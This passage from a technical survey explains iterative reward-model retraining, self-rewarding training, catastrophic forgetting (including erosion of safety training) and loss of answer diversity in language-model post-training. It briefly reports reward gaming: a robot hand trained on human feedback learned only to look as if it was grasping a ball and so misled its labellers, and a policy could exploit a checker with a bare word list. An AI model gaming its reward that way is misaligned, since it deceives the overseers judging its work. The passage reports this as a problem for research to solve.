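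By the fourth round the pooled reward model had 4,000 pairs to learn from and the others had 1,000, so part of its advantage probably came from having more data, especially if the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found applies here too. But the amount of data can't explain why training on only the newest pairs worked so much better in round four than in round one. The two rounds differed in which policy had written the pairs, but in both, the reward model had 1,000 pairs and the same starting weights, and the policy being trained started from the supervised model.

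They also tried combining the reward models themselves. One method averaged the scores of all the reward models so far, another took the lowest score, and a third averaged the models' weights into a single model. At 70 million parameters, none clearly beat using the latest reward model. At 160 million, by round four, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both did nearly as well as pooling the data. Both methods run every past reward model on every rollout, so scoring takes more compute each round.

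The largest risk came from the choice of starting policy. Restarting from the supervised model each round was the most reliable. Continuing from the last round's policy led to overoptimisation again in round two, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy: after so much training, the policy's outputs had become too predictable for it to find better ones. Starting partway between the last round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but it could not recover the worst runs and never matched a full restart.

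With pooled data and full restarts, the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed every round, but gains flattened after about the third. They fell well short of the predicted growth in proportion to $k$, although that prediction assumes each round continues from the last, and here the policy was restarted. Some of the remaining error was not visible in the average scores. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the mismatch still grew at high divergence in every round.

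Repeatedly retraining the reward model and the policy isn't guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if retraining it on outputs from the policy it produced would leave it unchanged. Repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. That condition generally fails with PPO, because a small change in reward can produce a very different policy.

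These experiments used very small models, and the 7-billion-parameter judge applied one consistent standard throughout, which a group of human annotators would not. The failure of continued policies is good evidence that recovery can be difficult, but it provides little evidence about how often larger systems would need to recover.

### Continuing from the last weights

Training on a stream normally continues from the last weights, since a restart would mean relearning everything since the beginning. A strict streaming set-up also rules out pooling old preference pairs with new ones. Where developers can store old pairs, retraining a reward model on all of them still takes more compute each round, and changing preferences can make old labels wrong. A developer could keep the pairs and periodically rebuild the policy offline from the supervised model, which turns the stream back into a series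 of rounds.

Stopping each round before the policy overoptimises the reward model is a cheaper precaution. The gold score that would show when to stop is available only in simulations, so in practice developers have to pay people to compare recent outputs with older ones.

The 2025 experiments by Ackermann and colleagues suggest that continuing from the last weights isn't always harmful. They used Pythia and Qwen models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters and trained the policy in stages, keeping its weights from one stage to the next. Going from two stages to three raised the win rate in five of six settings. Their KL coefficient was 0.05, 500 times that of Wolf and colleagues, although the reward scales differ. Their policies may never have degraded enough to need correcting.

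They collected no new labels between stages. Instead they retrained the reward model on the original pairs, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be likelier to write. The exact weight for a pair is

$$w=\frac{\pi_k(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_k(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}$$

These ratios vary so widely that a few pairs can dominate, so the method raises each ratio to the power 0.001. This shrinks a millionfold difference to about 1.4%, leaving only a mild correction. The method also moves the KL reference to the latest policy at each stage, which mattered more than the correction on Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B.

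| Training method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% |
| Reference moved, original reward model kept | 67.5% |
| Reference moved, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Reference moved, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the 1.1-point difference between the second and third rows could be chance. Reweighting also can't add information missing from the original data. If none of the original answers was longer than 200 words, no choice of weights will train the reward model to penalize 500-word answers because readers dislike them.

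### When the model judges itself

In self-rewarding training, one model both writes answers and judges them. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Developers first train a model on examples of answers and judgements. The model then writes several answers to each prompt (seven in Wang and colleagues' experiments) and rates each one out of five. The highest-rated and lowest-rated answers become a preference pair for DPO, and the updated model writes and judges the next batch.

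The judge is never older than the policy because they share the same weights, but no new information about human preferences enters the loop. If the model overrates long answers, it will train itself to write them, and its successor will probably overrate them too. If each round's policy also becomes the next round's reference model, these errors add up, and *TPMM-DPO* warns that performance can swing from round to round.

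The training signal also weakens as the model improves, because the worst of its seven answers gets better and the answers become less varied. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the pairs from a self-rewarding Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine over the rounds. If a gap of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale shrank that much, the better answer's predicted win rate would fall from 73% to 53%. The five-point scale weakens the signal further because, as *IPO* (2025) observed, it often gives both answers the same rating.

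Wang and colleagues argue that the updates themselves must fade. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The factor in round brackets lies between 0 and 1. The difference in square brackets is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. If those representations became identical, the update would be zero.

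Their remedy keeps a gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. They take the rejected answer from the starting model whenever that model's worst answer scores below the current model's worst. For the chosen answer, they train a temporary model one step ahead and use its best answer if it scores higher than the current model's best. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. Llama 3.1 8B began at 5.96%.

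| Round | Ordinary self-rewarding | Old rejected answers | Old rejected answers and temporary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.99% | 11.61% | 19.07% |
| 2 | 15.71% | 19.69% | 29.44% |
| 3 | 17.08% | 27.20% | – |
| 4 | 19.69% | 29.06% | – |

Each round with the temporary model needs two training runs, so two such rounds take about as much training as four ordinary ones. When the amount of training is equal, nearly all of the gain comes from the old rejected answers. Over these four rounds, the clearer contrast helped more than fresher rejected answers.

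Wang and colleagues say that the fading signal makes self-rewarding training collapse, but their results don't show a collapse. The ordinary method improved in every round on AlpacaEval, and its score on Arena-Hard fell from 9.4 to 8.8 in the last round, well within the margin of error. Training with an outside judge of 6 billion parameters worked about as well as self-judgement, and training with one of 13 billion worked clearly better, which suggests that the quality of the judgements also limited the model's performance.

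### Keeping the judge up to date

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly a fixed reward model goes out of date. It used four simple tasks in which a program or formula could compute the true reward, such as writing a short passage with as many different nouns as possible. A fixed reward model trained on 50,000 preferences still became less accurate on most of the tasks as the policy changed. On two of them, its accuracy fell at times to about 50%, no better than guessing.

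D2PO uses a small labelling budget to update the reward model. The policy trains by online DPO on pairs labelled by the reward model. At intervals, some pairs, usually those with the closest scores, go to a trusted labeller, which might be a person. These trusted labels update both the policy and the reward model, but the reward model never trains on its own labels. Its accuracy held up as the policy changed, and on some tasks it improved.

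D2PO's main benefit was that it needed fewer trusted labels. In a task that rewarded the use of 30 common words, it needed 100 trusted labels to match a policy trained only on 300 trusted labels. On arithmetic problems the advantage was unclear. In a more realistic test with Llama 2 7B and 500 labels from GPT-4, D2PO earned more reward than the alternatives, but AlpacaEval scores showed no consistent pattern. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also updates the policy and the reward model together to counter the shift in the policy's outputs.

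Singhal and colleagues also tried removing the separate judge and inferring preferences from the policy's own probabilities. Training failed to converge on two of the four tasks and went poorly on a third, perhaps because training on its own labelling errors worsened the policy's judgement. Self-judgement did best on the fourth task, where the true reward was a difference between two models' log-probabilities, which resembles the reward DPO uses. For most purposes, it therefore seems safer to keep the judge separate and train it only on trusted labels.

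New labels correct a reward model only if the labellers can tell good outputs from bad. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. More labels from the same people would have rewarded the same behaviour. Users of a deployed product can be misled too. The gold-model experiments leave out this problem because they treat the gold score as the truth.

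A checkable reward, such as a program that marks maths answers, is as valid for the policy's thousandth update as for its first, because it doesn't depend on a sample of past outputs. It also takes almost no compute to run. It suits tasks with definite answers, but the policy can still exploit anything the check doesn't measure. In the common-words task, the program counts correctly however far the policy drifts, but it would give full marks to a bare list of the 30 words.

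## Catastrophic forgetting: what new training erases

Even a perfect judge assesses only answers to the training prompts, so a model can lose other abilities without penalty. Developers detect these losses by rerunning old tests.

### Measuring forgetting

Suppose a developer trains one model to summarise, then to write code, then to translate, and tests all three skills after each stage.

| Stage just finished | Summarising | Coding | Translation |
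|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Coding | 70% | 75% | 41% |
| Translation | 65% | 77% | 85% |

Backward transfer is the average change in the earlier tasks' scores since the model finished training on each of them. If $a_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after stage $i$, and there are $T$ tasks,

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(a_{T,j}-a_{j,j}\big)$$

Summarising lost 15 points and coding gained 2, so backward transfer, the average of the two changes, is −6.5 points. A negative value means the model has forgotten on average, and a positive one means later training helped with earlier tasks.

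Backward transfer leaves out the abilities the model had before the first stage. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss of those abilities with the "drop", which is the model's average score on unrelated tests before training minus its average afterwards.

Average scores can hide forgetting within a single run. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked individual prompts over 450 updates of reinforcement learning. The model solved about 500 of them at some point, but later got roughly 190 of those wrong. Having the model review problems it had already mastered cut the number it forgot to about 155. Some of this forgetting is probably just chance, since an unchanged model that solves a problem half the time will often get it right once and wrong the next time.

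### Lower scores without lost abilities

A model whose score has fallen may still have the ability but need a different prompt, or it may give good answers in a form that the test marks as wrong. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat service whose model, after preference training, began to produce invalid output when writing JSON, a structured format that other software reads. A program would reject that output even if every fact in it was right. The model also started to introduce itself as "an AI assistant" instead of ChatGLM.

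In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate another model's solutions to arithmetic puzzles, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat requests, fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. Training on ten thousand puzzles is unlikely to have destroyed all of the model's conversational ability. The model may instead have learned to treat every request as a puzzle, though the researchers didn't test this. They cite earlier studies in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining restored abilities that had seemed lost.

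*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) avoided the problem of answer formats by comparing models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. Models trained with RL scored 0.94 against the original model, and models trained to imitate example answers scored 0.56, where 1 means the same pattern of similarities between paragraphs. Both had learned the new task about equally well. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise found that RL left more of a model's internal circuits intact, although it learned the new task more slowly. These measurements show that imitation changed the models more deeply, but they don't show which abilities could no longer be recovered.

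### A law of forgetting

In its main experiments, *RL's Razor* compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. The RL runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For each task and method, they tried many training settings, then tested the language models on six general benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

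Models trained with RL improved on the new task while their scores on earlier tasks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar new-task scores only with substantial forgetting. In maths, even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop in scores on earlier tasks.

To find out why, they built a toy task that needed little enough compute to run hundreds of times. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the network could get a perfect score in many ways. They then trained the network on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. The table shows how well various measurements predicted the forgetting, where an $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit.

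| Measurement | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\Vert\,\pi)$ | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$ | 0.93 |
| Change in the network's activations | 0.52 |
| Change in the weights | 0.34 |

The best predictor of forgetting averages over the original model's outputs, so it rises steeply when the new model stops giving answers that the original favoured. The penalty in the usual training objective runs in the opposite direction, averaging over the new model's outputs. In the language models, the same relationship held with an $R^2$ of 0.71. A developer can calculate the predictor without any old data, so it would be a practical warning sign if the relationship held in general.

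### Why a model's own samples keep it close

Suppose a model answers a question with A 40% of the time, B 10% of the time and C 50% of the time, and that A and B are both correct. RL makes the correct samples more likely. If it removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B the same, the model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. Now suppose a teacher's examples always use B. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards giving B every time, which is just as accurate but further from the original model's distribution.

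For any policy $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big)-\log\pi_0(\text{correct})$$

The last term, here $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats, is unavoidable for any policy that stops giving wrong answers. The other term is zero only if $q$ keeps the original proportions among the correct answers. For the always-B policy, it is $\ln 5\approx1.61$ nats, which brings the total to 2.30.

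Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the nearest perfect policy, under assumptions that neural networks generally don't satisfy. The theorem also uses the direction of KL divergence that ranked second in the table, although both directions were almost equally good predictors in the toy task.

If distance from the original model causes forgetting, supervised fine-tuning should do well when its examples lie close to that model. In the toy task, the researchers could calculate which always-correct labelling was closest to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels forgot even less than RL, presumably because RL has to approach that labelling through noisy samples. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of an RL-trained model gave about the same trade-off as RL. The training algorithm therefore mattered less than the distribution the model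 learned.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting to certain tokens in the example answers used for training. The model assigns these tokens very low probability and assigns nearly all the probability to a different token. Such tokens are rare in a model's own samples. When training ignored tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and the model's uncertainty, forgetting almost disappeared on the benchmarks tested.

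Unlike supervised fine-tuning, RL and preference training also learn from bad answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this explained the difference in forgetting by comparing four methods on chemistry questions. A simplified form of RL that learned only from correct samples forgot about as little as GRPO. SimPO, an offline preference method similar to DPO, learned from both good and bad answers but forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. These results suggest that preference pairs written by other models offer little protection against forgetting.

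### Two peaks instead of one

The idea that RL should forget less than supervised fine-tuning is surprising in one respect, because one might expect the opposite from their objectives. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the divergence from the target distribution to the policy, which heavily penalises the policy for missing anything the target covers. RL with a KL penalty minimises the divergence in the other direction, which allows the policy to abandon answers with only a limited penalty.

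Chen and colleagues explored this puzzle with one-dimensional bell curves. Their target had an old peak, representing existing knowledge, and a smaller new peak, representing the task to learn. When the policy was a single bell curve, it did forget slightly less under the supervised objective. By the time it had learned the new peak, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under the supervised objective and 0.70 under RL, on a scale from 0 to 1.

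The result reversed when the policy had two peaks, one of them already on the old knowledge. The supervised objective drew samples from the new target, where the policy had little probability. Training therefore stretched the spare peak and took probability from the old one, and the overlap with the old knowledge fell by 0.12. The RL objective drew samples from the policy itself, so training could move the spare peak to the new target and leave the old one largely intact. However, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far enough away. A language model already has many kinds of behaviour, so it probably resembles the two-peak case more closely.

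They then trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell shows the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on other tests, including two safety tests. REINFORCE is a basic RL algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't compare each answer's reward with the group average.

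| Trained task | GRPO | REINFORCE | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 18.4 / 3.4 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| General knowledge | 14.6 / −0.2 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 11.1 / 38.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 60.4 / −0.5 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 25.5 / 36.4 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. How recently the model had generated its training data mattered much more. Supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers caused severe forgetting, but regenerating the answers with the current model at the start of each pass through the data left little or none. Iterative training, which updates the data-generating model only occasionally, may therefore provide most of fully online training's protection against forgetting.

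### Rival explanations

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, agree that RL causes less forgetting and that the KL penalty isn't the main reason. But they attribute the difference to the form of RL's gradient updates, particularly how the algorithm scales each answer's influence by its relative reward.

REINFORCE is the main evidence against this, because it lacks that scaling and still forgot far less than supervised fine-tuning. The chemistry experiment that used only correct samples gives some support to the same conclusion. But on instruction following, REINFORCE forgot more than twice as much as GRPO while learning slightly less, so the scaling may also help. Both results also come from training on one task at a time, whereas Lai and colleagues trained on a sequence of tasks.

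The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may also affect how much a model forgets. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested its effect separately from that of the data source. They trained small models to match a larger teacher's probabilities for every token, using text written either by the teacher or by the small model itself. At a low learning rate, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The source of the text made much less difference.

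With the better of Piskorz and colleagues' two losses, the low learning rate also barely reduced performance on the new task. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues found that a low rate reduced forgetting but left the model short of the target score, even with more training. Small updates may have been enough in the first study but not the second because a teacher's probabilities for every possible token carry more information than a single written answer. Small updates don't guarantee protection, though, since the 8-billion-parameter models in *Retaining by Doing* forgot heavily under supervised fine-tuning at half of Piskorz and colleagues' low rate. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also found more forgetting when a model imitated its teacher's successful answers than when the teacher guided it on its own samples.

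### Chat training that cost a model its maths

Nearly all of the evidence that on-policy data protects a model comes from tasks with checkable answers. Lanchantin and colleagues studied training with a reward model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B by online DPO on maths problems, chat requests, or both, and tested it on Math500 (maths problems) and Arena-Hard (difficult chat requests).

| Training | Math500 | Arena-Hard |
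|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 61.2 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Adding chat training after maths training reduced the maths score by 25.4 points, to well below that of the untuned model. The standard errors were only about 1.5 points. This loss occurred even though the current model had just written every answer in the training pairs, as the theory recommends. In the reverse order, maths training raised the chat score by 11.9 points (positive backward transfer). Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that this is because chat benchmarks include some maths and coding questions.

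Training length can't explain much of the loss. Chat training lasted at most 1,500 updates from the untuned model and at most 15,000 from the maths model, yet the final maths scores were within two points of each other. For the longer run, the researchers even chose which version to keep using a combined score that included maths. Still, the RL runs in *Retaining by Doing* took only about 200 to 300 updates, so length could account for part of the difference between the two studies.

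DPO is unlikely to be the cause, since maths training with the same loss raised the chat score. That leaves the reward and the settings used with it. Once a policy's answers are all correct, further changes can't raise a checkable reward. If the policy already solves a problem a quarter of the time, the nearest policy that always solves it is only $\ln 4\approx1.39$ nats away. With a reward model, some other answer can nearly always score higher. A policy that gives only the best one in a million of its original answers is at least 13.8 nats from the original policy, and there may be better-scoring answers still. The argument for nearby solutions depends on many answers being equally good, but a reward model seldom gives two answers the same score.

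The reward model may therefore have caused the forgetting through the size of the KL shift it produced. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't report the divergence between their models, so this remains a hypothesis. The lower $\beta$ for chat could also have contributed. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of an answer by about 22,000 at the optimum of the penalised objective. Running chat training with the maths settings would help separate the two causes.

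Some of the drop in maths scores may also come from a change in answer style. The maths prompt requires a fixed closing sentence with the answer in a box, and the chat reward model scored long answers higher. Marking the reasoning by hand, or giving the model a few worked examples, would show how much ability remained.

Training on both tasks together avoided nearly all the loss and lowered the maths score by only 1.4 points compared with training on maths alone. When the old task's data is no longer fully available, replaying some of it is the closest substitute.

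### Which prompts to measure on

The law from *RL's Razor* has had mixed results in tests by other researchers. Across several models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between forgetting and KL divergence from the starting model. Squaring this gives 0.27, much lower than the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*, although that figure came from fitting a curve. GRPO on arithmetic puzzles moved a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 70.6 nats without lowering its scores on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own early answers to general knowledge questions moved it by only 3.0 nats but lowered its scores on other tasks by 14.0 points.

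*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, with only six results for each combination of model and task. More divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), KL divergence tracked forgetting when training tried random changes to the weights. It did not under GRPO, where performance on the old task stayed stable and there was little forgetting to predict. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of drift and found two models that had moved almost exactly the same distance, although one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

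Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the divergence has to be measured on prompts from the old task. They prove that the change in an old task's average reward is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\bar D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token from the old policy to the new one, on answers that the old policy writes to old prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token guarantees a loss of no more than 22 percentage points. At 0.002 nats the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing. It is too loose to forecast a score, but it identifies a quantity that limits forgetting, and divergence on the new task has no such guarantee. The new task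 can serve as a substitute only if its prompts resemble the old ones.

### Several tasks in a row

Luo and colleagues also questioned the evidence that RL causes little forgetting when a model learns a sequence of tasks. They point out that Lai and colleagues used datasets published two to seven years before the model, so its pretraining data may have included similar material. For their own test, they trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent visual reasoning tasks in turn, ranging from navigation to financial charts. Backward transfer, the change in earlier tasks' scores after training on later ones, can be calculated from their averages because the last task contributes no change.

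| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average at the end | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | −28.1 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | −13.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | −8.2 |
| GSPO (a variant of GRPO) | 70.1% | 55.9% | −17.7 |
| CPO (their own method) | 69.7% | 67.3% | −3.0 |

RL caused roughly half as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, but the amount was still substantial. After training on the whole sequence of tasks, GRPO's navigation score was 15.3%, lower than the untuned model's 20.8%. Luo and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty on the current task doesn't reliably prevent forgetting, since its effect on final accuracy was inconsistent across model sizes. In this 4-billion-parameter model, though, the penalty reduced forgetting by more than a third.

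*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when a large pretrained robot model learned one task after another through RL with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Removing any one of RL, LoRA and the large pretrained model brought catastrophic forgetting back.

### Loss of safety behaviour

Safety training is often an early stage, so later stages can erase it. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports that, on the TRACE benchmark, training models on a series of new tasks weakened their safety behaviour, ability to follow instructions and general skills.

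*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) measured the loss more directly. The researchers trained models of several sizes for safety with GRPO, then fine-tuned them on school maths problems, using settings that ranged from gentle to aggressive. The further a model moved from its safety-trained version, the lower its rewards for safety and helpfulness. Helpfulness fell in all the models at a distance of around 0.3 nats per token. Nothing in the maths problems encouraged unsafe answers, and a developer who tested only maths would have missed the change.

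Larger models lost less in this experiment, but the evidence on model size is mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the survey cites a study in which forgetting worsened as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones.

### Keeping old behaviour without old data

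Developers can't always keep old prompts, because of privacy or cost. CPO (continual policy optimisation) protects weights instead. After each task, it finds the weights that moved most, on the theory that the task depends on them. During later tasks, it adds a penalty proportional to how far those weights move. The standard version reached a final average of 67.3%. Protecting a random set of weights of the same size barely helped, giving 56.2%, and using squared distances in the penalty gave 57.4%. Luo and colleagues explain that a squared penalty allows many small changes, which can add up.

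*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead changes the reward to favour rollouts that stay close to the policy from the previous task. On image classification with new categories added over time, this raised accuracy from 74.7% with GRPO to 85.9%. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) moves some of the learning from the weights to the prompt. After three tasks in a row, its average score was 7.4 points higher than plain RL's.

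In preference training, Hou and colleagues added a second loss to PPO that kept the model imitating a small number of human-written answers for particular tasks. CPPO and COPR were two early methods for preferences that arrive in stages. CPPO gave each rollout one weight for learning the new preferences and another for preserving the old policy, based on the rollout's reward and probability. COPR worked out the best policy for each earlier set of preferences and kept the new policy close to it.

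All of these methods try to preserve old behaviour, which is a problem when preferences change. If a model rightly drops an outdated preference, it will score badly on the old preference test, and backward transfer will count that as forgetting. Developers need to remove outdated preferences from the tests before calculating backward transfer. CPO's set of protected weights also grows with every task and never shrinks, so it may permanently protect weights that produce outdated behaviour.

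## Loss of diversity in the model's answers

A model can keep its old abilities while its answers become repetitive. This happens on the prompts it trains on, often while its accuracy on them is rising, so neither the reward curve nor a test for forgetting will reveal it.

### Tokens, wording and ideas

Researchers measure variety in the model's choice of tokens, in its wording and in its ideas. Next-token entropy measures how undecided the model is at each step of writing:

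$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. It is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely. Training software usually averages it over all the tokens in the rollouts. To measure wording, researchers sample many answers to one prompt and count the distinct short runs of words. For ideas, a separate model usually turns each answer into a vector representing its meaning, and the score is the average distance between the vectors. In maths, researchers also count distinct equations.

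These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a model might write 200-token solutions to a geometry problem, half using coordinates and half using similar triangles, with the first token determining the method. That choice contributes 0.69 nats at one position, or 0.0035 nats per token on average, so average entropy barely changes if training eliminates one method. If the model also starts using two synonyms equally often at each of 20 places, that adds 0.069 nats per token, and average entropy rises even though only one method remains, with over a million possible wordings.

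Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found this pattern in Olmo 3, a family of open models with a released copy from every training stage. On story prompts, the wording score of the version trained to reason rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, adjusted the sampling settings so that a base model and its preference-trained version had similar variety in short runs of words, but the preference-trained model still reused long passages. For a typical prompt, its most common run of ten words appeared in about 60 of 100 answers.

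### Better at one attempt, worse at many

For tasks with checkable answers, the usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the model solves problem $x$ with probability $p_x$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-(1-p_x)^k\big]$$

Before training, a model might solve the first of two test problems on 50% of attempts and the second on 5%. After training, it might solve the first on 90% and the second on 1%.

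| Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 56.1% | 52.0% |
| 16 | 78.0% | 57.4% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 73.7% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt and much worse with 64. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) saw a milder version of this effect in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths with a right-or-wrong reward. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, the share of problems solved on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt (pass@1), but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts (pass@256).

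*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar crossover in a 14-billion-parameter model and concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities without adding any. The model's pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, which matches a fall from 20 to 19 solved problems out of 30, so the drop may reflect a single problem. Chen and colleagues also dispute the conclusion. They tracked problems that the starting model had failed on all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable early in training. More problems became unsolvable than solvable, so the total fell even though the model had learned something new.

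*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable in a simplified setting where the model chooses from a set of strategies shared by all prompts. If each strategy works well on some prompts and badly on others, any update that raises pass@1 must lower success on at least one prompt.

Pass@k can also miss a loss of diversity, because 64 copies of one correct solution count the same as 64 different correct ones. Rath (2026) found in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that correct solutions from a GRPO-trained model had 15% less varied wording than those from another training method. Neither method consistently scored higher at pass@8 or pass@32.

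### Why training narrows the answers

The exact solution to KL-penalised training, given earlier, fixes the ratio between any two answers to a prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose the reference model uses correct method A 9% of the time and correct method B 1% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. If both methods earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, a very small $\beta$ takes the model close to 90% A and 10% B. Both methods are now about ten times as common, but their ratio is still 9:1. The objective doesn't favour using the two methods equally, so if an earlier stage of training made B rare relative to A, the penalty preserves that imbalance.

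A small $\beta$ amplifies even slight differences in reward. At $\beta=0.01$, a difference of 0.05 turns a 50:50 split into 99.3% and 0.7%. A reward model can give equally good answers different scores, and the differences may favour answers that are already common. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators prefer answers that base models consider more probable, even among equally correct ones. If such a bias added $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the reward, the 9:1 ratio would become 81:1.

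GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the distribution that maximises the objective is often narrow, so a better optimiser would only reach it sooner. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues the opposite, because the exact solution gives every answer a probability above zero. This is true, but it is a weak guarantee because that probability could be as low as one in a billion.

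Training can narrow the range of answers further on the way to the solution. In the simplest case, each answer has its own adjustable score, and the scores determine the probabilities. The average update to an answer's score is proportional to the answer's probability, so method A's score rises nine times as fast as method B's. Without a KL penalty, the ratio between A and B widens from 9:1 to about 72:1 by the time the model reaches 90% accuracy. Method B's probability is then 1.2%, barely higher than at the start.

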